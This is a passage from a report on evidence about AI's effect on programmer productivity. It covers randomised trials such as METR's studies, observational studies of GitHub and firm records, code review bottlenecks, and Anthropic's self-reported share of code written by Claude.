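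None of these tests covers the whole of a product manager's job. SWE-Lancer starts after someone has decided that the work is worth paying for, and the Remote Labor Index ends when a client would accept the result. Epoch AI's tasks come closer, but someone had chosen them too. Mollick's newsletter is the only case here in which a model chose the product, and that product had no customers. A stronger test would give models and product managers the same budget and access to customers, let each choose what to build, and compare the results after a year, though the models would be several versions out of date by then.

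## Randomised trials of developer speed

In most of the tests so far, a model worked alone, but developers usually work alongside one. A developer can save time with a model that fails half its tasks on its own, or lose time repairing code from one that scores well. Researchers can find out which happens by timing developers with and without AI.

### What randomisation adds

If the ticket company compares developers who use an agent with colleagues who don't, the users may finish more work because the agent helps them or because the most productive developers were the first to try it. If the company instead assigns the agent by coin flip, the two groups differ in skill and motivation only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. They usually report a 95% interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. If the interval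 includes zero, the trial hasn't ruled out that AI makes no difference.

The coin can decide different things:

- If it assigns people, some developers get the tool and the others work without it. Developers differ so much in output that a trial of this kind may need thousands of them.
- If it assigns tasks, every developer does some tasks with AI and some without. This compares each person with themselves, so a trial needs far fewer people, but everyone has to agree to do part of their work without AI.
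- If it assigns models, everyone uses AI and the coin decides which model they get. Nobody has to give up AI, but the trial can't show how AI compares with no AI.

Trials of speed often report a time change:

time change = (average time with AI / average time without AI) − 1

A time change of −50% means that tasks take half as long, so the developer works twice as fast.

### Early trials of autocomplete

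Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested GitHub Copilot in May and June 2022, just before its full launch. They hired 95 freelancers through Upwork and asked each to write a very simple web server in JavaScript that passed 12 tests. Pay ranged from $20 to $160, depending on speed. They randomly assigned 45 freelancers to use Copilot and 50 to work without it.

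Thirty-five people in each group finished the task. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without, a reduction of 56% (confidence interval 21% to 89%). More people dropped out of the group without Copilot, so if the dropouts were mostly slow workers, the true gain was somewhat larger than measured.

A small new program with ready-made tests is close to ideal for autocomplete, partly because Codex's training data probably included many similar servers. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

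*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer, covering 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs. The companies ran the trials in 2022 and 2023 to decide whether to adopt Copilot, and randomised either individual developers or whole teams.

At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%. But by then developers in the control group, who had no access, had heard of such tools and wanted them too, so Microsoft ended the trial early.

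When few developers accept the offer of a tool, comparing those who were offered it with those who weren't understates its effect on users. Cui and colleagues in effect divided the difference in output by the difference in use. For example, if the offer raised a group's output by 5% and its use of Copilot by 20 percentage points, the estimated effect on users would be 25%. This estimate applies only to developers whom the offer persuaded to use Copilot, and dividing by a small difference in use makes it noisy. Output was already noisy, since Microsoft's developers completed no pull requests in about 63% of weeks.

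The intervals below are calculated from the study's standard errors:

| Company | Change in weekly pull requests | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Unnamed manufacturer | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| Combined | +26% | +6% to +46% |

The combined estimate gives more weight to more precise trials, so Microsoft's result accounts for about 64% of it. Accenture had abandoned another trial after a layoff that affected 42% of the participants. Including that trial lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

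If pull requests stayed the same size, completing 26% more of them in the same time would mean each took about 21% less time. But developers with Copilot may have split their work into smaller pull requests. The evidence on quality was mixed. After developers adopted Copilot, reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the code, while at Accenture the share of builds (attempts to turn the code into a running program) that succeeded fell by 17%.

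In both studies, less experienced developers seemed to gain more. Neither had looked closely at experts in code they knew well.

### METR's 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers for METR, which paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years and made 1,500 commits. The projects were about ten years old, averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

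The coin assigned tasks:

1. The developer lists real tasks from their project, such as bug reports and requested features, and forecasts how long each will take with AI and without it.
2. A simulated coin flip decides whether the developer may use AI on each task. If so, they can choose any tool, or none if they don't expect it to help.
3. The developer does the work, usually while recording the screen, then submits a pull request and makes any changes the reviewer asks for.
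4. The developer reports the total time, including the changes after review.

The developers defined the tasks before they were randomly assigned, so AI could not increase the number of tasks completed by splitting work into smaller pull requests, as it might have in the Copilot trials.

The developers completed 246 tasks that took two hours on average, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. On most of the tasks where AI was allowed, they used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

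The tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but slightly harder tasks had ended up in the AI group by chance. The analysis corrected for this using the developers' forecasts of how long each task would take, made before the tasks were randomly assigned.

### Felt speed and measured speed

The developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. By that later estimate, a task that takes an hour without AI would take 48 minutes with it, when the real figure was about 71 minutes. Outside experts were further off. Becker and colleagues asked 34 economists, who predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39%, and 54 machine-learning experts, who predicted 38%.

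The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time.

People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. The freelancers in Peng and colleagues' trial guessed that Copilot had raised their productivity by 35%, which was less than the measured gain. Subtracting a fixed amount therefore cannot correct such estimates, including newer ones such as the 1.4- to 2-fold median gain in the value of their work that technical workers reported in a METR survey.

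### Why these developers were slower

The screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and solved it without AI.

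AI was also less useful to the developers because they already knew the code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they rated as very familiar. One developer said that AI behaved like a new contributor, and another said that it lacked information about which odd-looking line had to stay because older data depended on it. METR's own maintainers had also been much faster than contractors, so AI could save much less time for the developers in this trial than for newcomers.

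The developers kept using AI even though it slowed them down and they were free to stop. Becker and colleagues think over-optimism is part of the reason, since a developer who believes a tool is helping has no reason to stop using it.

Inexperience with the tool doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but they slowed down by a similar amount to the rest, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Doing more work per task doesn't seem to explain it either. The developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast time when they had AI, but the slowdown was smaller among those who said their tasks had grown with AI.

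The team examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. It found some support for five and evidence against six, and could not settle the other ten. The study had only 16 developers, so each comparison rests on little data, and the team presents the results as suggestions about the cause. The slowdown itself is better supported, because it appeared under several ways of measuring and analysing the times.

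### How far one trial generalises

The interval from +2% to +39% doesn't account for differences between settings. Becker and colleagues warn that AI might well speed up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

A later reanalysis estimated what METR's result implies about AI's average effect across settings, using collections of trials in medicine and economics to gauge how much results for the same treatment usually vary. If AI's effect varies between settings as much as effects in the economics trials do, METR's result is compatible with an average change in task time anywhere from −55% to +193%. With the smaller variation typical of medicine, the range is −37% to +132%. Depending on the assumptions, the chance that early-2025 AI slowed developers down on average was between 66% and 79%.

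The ranges are so wide mainly because the reanalysis had to assume how much results vary between settings, which a single trial can't show. They are a good reason not to quote 19% as the effect of AI on programmers in general, even for early 2025, but they don't weaken the finding for experts on large, mature projects.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when better agents were available. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they don't trust its results. Ten of the original developers took part along with 47 new ones, whose projects included smaller and younger ones. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

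| Group | Time change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the follow-up include zero, so the trial does not show that AI saved time. It also had selection bias, meaning the people and tasks in the data differed systematically from those left out.

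Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. They were probably the ones who expected the most from it. If they were right, the trial excluded some of the largest gains and its estimate is too low.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

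A few such tasks can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer at the ticket company has eight tasks that take 2 hours each without AI and 1.9 hours with it, and two more that take 20 hours each without AI and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 19.2, a change of −66%. If the developer submits only the eight small tasks to the trial, the measured change is −5%.

The real effect was probably much less extreme, because METR thinks the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks. The argument also assumes that developers know where AI helps most, which the first trial gave reason to doubt. A separate analysis of the follow-up data gives this assumption some support. On tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, the time change was about −12%, compared with −5% on the rest. However, the analysis does not show how much of this difference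 could be due to chance.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the measured average time without AI is too short, which again makes the gain from AI look too small.

Running several agents at once also makes it hard to measure how long a task took. While an agent spends 30 minutes on a bug, the developer may be working on something else. If they count those 30 minutes towards the bug, AI looks slower than it was. If they count only the time they spent writing the prompt and reading the result, they may leave out the time they lost switching between tasks, which makes AI look faster than it was.

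Differences in quality can also cause error in either direction. Some developers said their finished work differed when they used AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. The change in time understates the benefit of AI if they wrote more tests or documentation with it, and overstates the benefit if they accepted worse code.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI and added to the selection bias. This makes it harder to conclude that better models caused the change from +19% to −18%.

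METR thinks that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that the true gain is probably larger than its estimates, but it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. This seems fair, since most of the known problems make the estimate too low, but the size of each problem's effect is unknown.

### Comparing a newer model with an older one

A trial can avoid refusals by letting everyone use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot from November that randomly assigned each participant to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants all had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training).

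People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as people using the older Opus 4.6 got in eight. They were about 1.8 times as fast (8 / 4.4), so they took 45% less time.

This design solves several of the follow-up's problems. Participants don't have to work without AI and can't choose their tasks, and the time an agent runs by itself matters less because the design measures active time. METR could also repeat the comparison for each new model and multiply the ratios to track progress, as long as the task leaves room for improvement.

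The gain is large for two models released only months apart. But the task had a clear score, the running time of a script, and models tend to do best on such tasks. The gain could be smaller for a developer who first has to work out what a customer wants. The pilot also can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. For example, if people with Opus 4.6 took twice as long as they would have without AI, those with Fable 5 would still have taken about 10% longer than people without AI. That is unlikely on this task, but the pilot alone doesn't rule it out.

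### What trials can still measure

METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, in which people might agree to work without AI for a while. It could also give everyone the same task, as Peng and colleagues did. Developers then couldn't hold back the tasks where AI helps most, but the researchers would have to choose a task that resembles real work. Randomly assigning developers, instead of tasks, to work with or without AI would also prevent this, but some participants would have to give up AI for all their tasks, so even more of them might refuse to take part.

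Even a well-run trial with a fixed list of tasks measures only part of AI's effect, because developers change what they work on once they have AI. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes the speed-up on tasks people did before they had AI from the speed-up on tasks they do now that they have it.

At the ticket company, a developer used to spend seven hours a day on repairs and one hour on prototypes, which are rough trial versions of new features. AI makes prototypes ten times as fast to build but doesn't help with repairs. The old day's work now takes 7.1 hours instead of 8, so the speed-up on old tasks is 1.13. Because prototypes are now quick to build, the developer spends four hours a day on them and four on repairs. Without AI, this new day's work would take 44 hours, so the speed-up on new tasks is 5.5.

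METR argues that the gain in the value of the work generally lies between the two. The developer would never have spent 40 hours on those prototypes without AI, so they can't all be worth what 40 hours of work would cost. A trial that fixes its tasks in advance gives a figure for those tasks, so researchers need to know what kind of tasks they were before applying the figure to a whole job.

Trials can also measure things other than speed, such as how much developers learn about an unfamiliar code library while AI helps them use it. Researchers can still compare AI with no AI if they recruit people who haven't adopted it yet. Few software developers still fit that description, but more people do in other fields that involve programming.

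Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomised trial. In March 2026, the company recruited social scientists who did not yet use coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, free use of Claude Code for two months. Over half a year, this group began 14% more empirical projects than the control group but produced no more papers.

The control group could also use AI, and 25% of it used AI for cleaning data, compared with 34% of those given free access. As in the Copilot trials, the difference between the groups shows the effect of offering free access, and the effect on those who took up the offer may be larger. Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own, and they produced more research than those who had not. The trial suggests that the agents did not cause all of that difference. So far, the agents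 have led people to start more work but not to finish more, though six months may be too short to finish a paper.

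## Records of developers and firms: from code written to software shipped

Fewer and fewer developers will agree to work without AI for a trial, but most of their work leaves a record anyway. GitHub stores the date of every public commit, pull request and release, and companies keep similar records. Economists have used these records to compare developers and firms before and after they adopted AI. The samples are much larger than in any trial, and researchers can see whether the extra code ended up in finished software. But nobody assigned the tools at random, so researchers need another way to estimate what would have happened without AI.

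### Comparing adopters with everyone else

An event study measures how people's output changes after they adopt a tool, and compares that with the change among similar people who had not adopted it. Suppose a developer at the ticket company goes from 10 commits a week to 15 after starting to use an agent, while a similar developer without an agent goes from 10 to 11. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, which is 4 commits a week, or 40%.

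This is correct only if, without the agent, the first developer's output would have changed as the second's did, an assumption called parallel trends. Researchers can check whether the two developers' output moved together before the first one adopted the agent, but they can't check whether it would have continued to. For example, if the first developer started using the agent because a big project was about to begin, their commits would have risen anyway.

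Studies of firms often use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on firms adopting at different times. If the ticket company adopts agents in March and a rival does so in November, the rival can serve as the comparison until November, when agents start to change its output too. The design also needs parallel trends, so the timing of adoption must be unrelated to how the firms would otherwise have developed. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, consider this plausible because a new tool has to pass security checks, legal approval and a pilot, and the time this takes varies between firms for reasons unrelated to their growth.

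The timing of adoption can bias a comparison. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found that firms were already adding software engineers before they bought Copilot, so a simple comparison linked Copilot to a 1.8% rise in the number of engineers. To avoid this bias, they compared firms by the dates of their contract reviews with GitHub, which had been scheduled before Copilot for companies went on sale. Firms with earlier reviews were offered Copilot earlier, regardless of their plans for growth. In this comparison, Copilot reduced the hiring of technical staff by 36%.

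### More than 100,000 developers on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub histories with Microsoft's internal data on who used Copilot. They dated each developer's adoption of AI tools by a Copilot subscription in 2022, a first use of Copilot's interactive agent, a first CLAUDE.md file or a first pull request from an autonomous agent. They then matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active at the same time a year earlier.

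They did not compare adopters with non-adopters from the same year because many apparent non-adopters were probably using AI without leaving a trace, and the rest may have been less committed developers. Their estimate of AI's effect therefore includes anything else that increased GitHub activity from one year to the next.

The matched developer also had to have opened a pull request at that time, because people tend to try new tools when they are busy. Comparing them with someone in a quiet week would make any tool seem to increase output.

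The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over:

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
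| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | +30% |

Commits rose by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% when interactive agents are included, and 180% with all three. These totals add up results for different people, since the autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted them in 2025.

The gains get much smaller from the top of the table to the bottom. Agents tend to write wordy code, which inflates line counts, but this can't explain the whole pattern, because the pattern also appears with autocomplete, where developers accept or reject each suggestion. Developers could also have split the same work into more commits and pull requests, but that would have inflated the gains in the middle of the table, and the average commit did not get shorter.

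The figure for projects counts how many repositories a developer contributed to in a week, not how many they finished. The figure for releases leaves out autonomous agents, which can't publish releases. It also covers only developers who had already published a release in the weeks before adoption (2,800 of the 17,346 Claude Code adopters). It therefore excludes people who published their first program thanks to an agent, who may account for a good part of what agents have added.

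Claude Code adopters published 29% more releases, while adopters of Codex and of Copilot's interactive agent published about as many as before. The tools themselves may explain this difference, or Claude Code may have attracted more skilled developers.

Demirer and colleagues fitted a production model to the autocomplete results and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. With an elasticity this low, extra code is of little use unless people also do more of the work that turns it into a release. The estimate comes from fitting two unknowns to five results, and the researchers call it suggestive.

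### Would any new tool look this good?

Developers may adopt a tool at the start of a busy period, even if they were no busier until then than the developers they were matched with. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by running the same analysis on two tools without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run.

Commits jumped after people adopted Docker or GitHub Pro, then fell back within about five weeks. In weeks 21 to 30, Docker adopters made 23% more commits than expected. The estimate for GitHub Pro was 14%, but it is based on only about 1,200 people, and Demirer and colleagues treat it as no effect.

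Docker may itself make developers more productive, so busy periods probably add at most 23 percentage points to the other estimates. Subtracting that much would reduce the estimate for interactive agents from 109% to 86%, still a large effect, and the one for autocomplete from 36% to only 13%. The autocomplete result is therefore much less secure, though the Copilot trials by Cui and colleagues also support a positive effect, and the 11% rise in pull requests in the table lies within their confidence interval.

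The timing of the gains also suggests that AI caused them. Among the earliest Claude Code adopters, the effect fell at first, levelled off, and then rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. The earliest Copilot adopters in 2022, whose model did not change during the study, showed no such rise. Model improvements therefore seem to explain the later gains better than practice does.

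Demirer and Musolff are paid research consultants for Microsoft. However, the study found far smaller gains in finished software than in code, so its main conclusion does not obviously promote Copilot.

### New apps, but no more use

If developers publish more software, some of it should turn up in app stores. Demirer and colleagues counted the new apps in four of them each month, leaving out those from large companies such as Apple and Google:

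| Store | New apps per month before | New apps per month in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 (April) |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025, after years of decline) | about 60,000 |
| Chrome Web Store | about 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 |

The fourth store, SourceForge, which offers older kinds of desktop software, showed no acceleration.

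Total use of new apps did not grow. For each month's new apps, the team added up downloads over the first three months, or ratings for Apple's store. The totals stayed flat on Apple's and Google's stores and kept falling on Chrome's. The share of new apps with almost no audience grew. On the App Store, the share with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%, and on Chrome the share with fewer than 10 downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

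Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps did not help people find ones that suit them better. This seems too strong. The share of App Store apps that reached 10 ratings fell from 21% to 14%, but the number that reached it would still have grown if the number of new apps rose by more than half. By April 2026, the number of new apps had at least doubled. Some of these apps may suit a few people very well without adding to total use, because people have limited time to spend on their phones.

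The flat totals show that there had been no surge in very popular new apps by early 2026. The new apps may be worse, or people may have trouble finding the good ones among so many, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. If the ticket company's app competes with twice as many others, it may get fewer downloads even if its quality hasn't changed.

### Inside 718 companies

Chen and Stratton studied software teams at 718 firms rather than public GitHub projects, which include many hobby projects. The August 2026 version of their paper covers about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026. The records come from an analytics company that firms pay to monitor their engineering teams. These records include code changes, calendar entries, tasks in Jira (a program teams use to track work), and the use of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

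After firms adopted AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions in a chat window, lines of code rose by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, and all three increases were significant.

To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted the Jira tasks that teams resolved, which happens once the code is running in the product. They also counted whole projects or features, which Jira calls epics. Both counts rose slightly, but neither increase was statistically significant. For agents, the estimates rule out a gain of more than 12%.

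Teams might have finished the same number of tasks but taken on bigger ones. To check, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict from each task's written description how long an engineer would need, and found no change in the average predicted time. This check can't detect changes in task size that the descriptions don't reflect.

### The queue for code review

Much of the missing output was waiting for code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes went back for revision.

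Chen and Stratton updated the paper on 14 November with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives the new figures, which cover 655 firms, 720,542 engineers and 445 million events:

| Change after firms adopted agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved tasks | not significant, at most +12% | +14% (borderline) |
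| Time from submission to approval | longer | +56% |
| Comments per change | more | +39% |

The new estimate for resolved tasks is higher than the 12% maximum in the August version. Both results can be right, because the update adds five months in which models improved and covers a somewhat different set of firms. But the 12% maximum applied only to the agents that firms had used up to March 2026, and it is already out of date.

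The queue of open pull requests grows quickly when more are submitted and each waits longer, because its average length equals the number submitted per day times the days each one waits. If the ticket company's developers submit 10 a day and approval takes two days, 20 are open on average. With 36% more pull requests and a 56% longer wait, about 42 are open. Each may conflict with the others, since they all change the same program.

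More code alone would lengthen the queue, but it wouldn't increase the number of comments on each change. Bigger changes explain little of the increase, because the figures for lines and pull requests imply that the average pull request grew by only about 6%. The code may need more correction, which is how Chen and Stratton treat the increase in their model. Some of the comments may also come from AI review tools, which 79% of the firms had adopted, although people still did most of the reviewing.

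Chen and Stratton estimate that firms responded by spending 23% less labour on coding and 43% more on review. Firms can't easily clear the review bottleneck by hiring, because in 83% of reviews the reviewer already knew the code. A new engineer at the ticket company would need months of work on the payment system before they could safely approve changes to it.

The slower reviews seem to have protected users to some extent, since bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had argued that most teams approve AI code without reading it properly, but withdrew the claim after seeing these results. Woodruff still cautions that firms which pay for analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are a poor guide to serious failures. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed said that AI-written changes had caused outages at their company,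 which now requires a senior engineer to approve such code.

Jellyfish, the company that supplied the records, suggested other reasons for the gap when it presented an early version of the study. Teams may spend the time they save on tests and documentation, or they may use AI mostly for low-risk repairs instead of new features. Faster coding also doesn't help a team that is waiting for someone to decide what to build. The review figures don't rule out these reasons, and they wouldn't include the delay if a product manager took two weeks to settle the rules for ticket transfers.

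Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises 58% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises 341%. These numbers depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions, but they give firms a strong reason to speed up review. Woodruff worries that some firms will do so by letting one model approve another's code, which shortens the wait even if no one has understood the change.

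### Employment at the same firms

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. Their August estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total workforce, as counted on LinkedIn, and a fall of more than 13.8% in the number of engineers. The second limit is loose. If the ticket company had 100 engineers and 13 of them lost their jobs because of agents, that loss would still be consistent with the estimates.

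The 36% fall in technical hiring that Raymond and Dillon found can be consistent with this. They found no detectable change in the number of people leaving, so employment would shrink only slowly. If the ticket company normally hires 15 engineers a year and cuts that by 36%, it has about five fewer engineers after a year, well within Chen and Stratton's limit. The 36% estimate is also very uncertain, with an interval from 3% to 65%, and it applies to firms whose decision to buy Copilot depended on the date of their contract review.

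### Detecting AI-written functions

Both GitHub histories and company records show when people started using a tool, but not how much of their code it wrote. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated this from the code itself. They trained a program to tell AI-written Python functions from human ones in four steps:

1. They collected functions that people had certainly written, mostly from 2018, before capable models existed.
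2. One language model described each function in English.
3. A second model wrote a new function from that description. This gave pairs of functions that did nearly the same job, one by a person and one by a model.
4. The program learned to tell them apart from features such as the wording, the comments and the way data moves through the function.

Given an AI-written function and a human-written one, both new to it, the program rated the first as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time. The team then applied it to 31 million functions from 2019 to 2024. The program may miss AI code that a developer has edited heavily, and it may label human code as AI-written if people start to write more like the models they use.

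In the version that *Science* published in 2026, AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions by US developers at the end of 2024. To measure the effect on output, the study compared each developer's commits in quarters of heavier and lighter AI use, after allowing for general trends. AI use at the 29% level was associated with 3.6% more commits. As a check, the 2025 version also included data from the years before such tools existed, when every function labelled AI-written was a false positive. These false positives did not predict output.

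Experienced developers received nearly all of the gain, even though newcomers used AI more. In the 2025 version, people who had just joined GitHub used AI for 41% of their code, compared with 28% for the most experienced. The Copilot trials had suggested that less experienced developers gain more, and Demirer and colleagues found the largest percentage gains among the least active. Low activity doesn't necessarily mean inexperience, though, because a senior engineer who works mostly on company code and makes few public commits counts as inactive on GitHub.

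Daniotti and colleagues' 3.6% is also far below the 36% that Demirer and colleagues found for autocomplete. Daniotti and colleagues measured how output changed as people used more or less AI, and errors in detecting AI code tend to make such an estimate too small. They say their design is not ideal for establishing cause and effect, and note that Cui and colleagues' trials had found about 14% more commits. All their data predate the spread of interactive agents, so the 3.6% does not estimate the effect of agents.

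### Why the gains look so different

Demirer and colleagues found that pull requests more than doubled with agents, while Chen and Stratton found a rise of 23%, or 36% in the update. Part of the difference comes from who counts as an adopter. Demirer and colleagues followed individuals who chose to use an agent. Chen and Stratton studied firms, and a firm counts as an adopter even if many of its engineers rarely open the tool. If three of the ticket company's ten developers double their output and the other seven don't change theirs, the company's output rises by only 30%.

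Another part arises because Demirer and colleagues calculated a percentage change for each developer and then averaged those percentages. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. The median Claude Code adopter had made three public commits a week before adoption, so small changes could produce large percentages.

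The team's results for four activity groups allow a rough correction. For interactive agents, the gain in commits was 217% in the least active quarter of developers and 62% in the most active. Weighting each group by its earlier commits lowers the overall gain from 109% to about 70%. The same calculation lowers the total gain for all three generations from 180% to about 104%. Commits by these developers as a group therefore roughly doubled, still a much larger gain than the firms saw.

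The kind of code also matters, because the owner of a small public project can merge a change without asking anyone, while a company engineer usually has to wait for a colleague to approve it. The choice of comparison group may also widen the gap between the results for individuals and firms. Some engineers at firms without official agents probably used AI anyway, which makes the effect on firms look too small. For individuals, a comparison with the previous year can make the effect look too large.

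Despite these differences, a similar fraction of the gain in pull requests reached finished work in both studies. For interactive agents on GitHub, releases rose by 20% and pull requests by 65%, a ratio of about 0.3. In the November figures for firms, resolved tasks rose by 14% and pull requests by 36%, a ratio of about 0.4. Releases and resolved tasks differ, so the ratios are only roughly comparable. But the studies used different data and methods, and in both, finished work rose by well under half as much as pull requests in percentage terms.

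Neither study measures the value of what people finished. A release that fixes a typo counts as much as one that lets customers transfer tickets. Downloads and bug reports are only indirect signs of quality, and a program can be hard to maintain for years before users notice.

Both also miss much of the software that people make for themselves. If an accountant at the ticket company has an agent write a small program to check the monthly accounts, the program won't appear in an app store, and probably not in Jira either. Agents may have increased this kind of software the most, because it often needs no review and only has to work for one user.

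These studies also don't cover the models of late 2026. Demirer and colleagues studied people who adopted agents in 2025, and even the November update of Chen and Stratton's study uses data that end in August 2026. The update's larger estimates suggest that the gains in both code and finished work were still growing then.

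## What AI companies and developers report about themselves

Most of the evidence on how the newest models perform in real work comes from the companies that build them and from developers describing their own experience. Engineers at these companies use AI more than almost anyone else, and some of their models are not available to the public. But the companies sell coding tools, which gives them a reason to report good results, and developers who are asked how much AI helps have to guess how much they would have done without it.

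### Over 90% of the code

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The Chinese news site 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) takes both figures from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public. US law makes companies liable for false statements in such filings, so these figures deserve more trust than remarks at a conference. But Anthropic chose what to count and had a reason to choose something impressive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as a business plan built on AI that improves AI.

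Anthropic and its staff have given different figures for how much of the company's code AI writes. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October 2025 that AI wrote about 90% of the code on most of the company's teams, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. In January 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic put the figure across the company at "pretty much 100%" in a post on X, which Fortune (2026) quotes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a lower share, "more than 80%", for May 2026.

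These numbers probably differ because they cover different code. The 80% includes only code merged into the company's codebase. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's leadership put the share at more than 90% when counting scripts and experiments as well.

The share of code an agent writes is also different from the share of work it does. Suppose a developer at the ticket company spends three hours of an eight-hour day writing code and the other five in meetings, reviewing changes and asking the finance department what it needs. If an agent does 90% of the writing, the same work takes the developer 5.3 hours, which is about 1.5 times as fast. The real gain is smaller, because the developer also has to instruct the agent and check its code.

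Lines of code are also a flawed measure of output, because pasting the code for a 5% fee into ten files adds more lines than writing one shared function, and deleting dead code adds none. Demirer and colleagues found that interactive agents raised the number of changed lines on GitHub far more than the number of releases.

Anthropic's two figures are also hard to reconcile. If people wrote the remaining 10% of the code, each engineer would be writing up to 4.5 times as much by hand as in 2024. More likely, Claude's share is well above 90%, or the two figures count different things. If Claude's share were 98%, each engineer would be writing slightly less by hand than in 2024. In the second quarter, the typical engineer merged only eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, so either output per engineer rose more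 than fivefold within one quarter or Anthropic changed how it counts.

The increase in lines merged per engineer is still good evidence that agents now do most of the low-level programming at Anthropic. The figure stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code itself, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. It is unlikely that something else caused both changes.

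The increase in the company's useful work is much less clear. In an internal poll of 130 research staff, reported alongside the eightfold figure, the median estimate was about four times as much output.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

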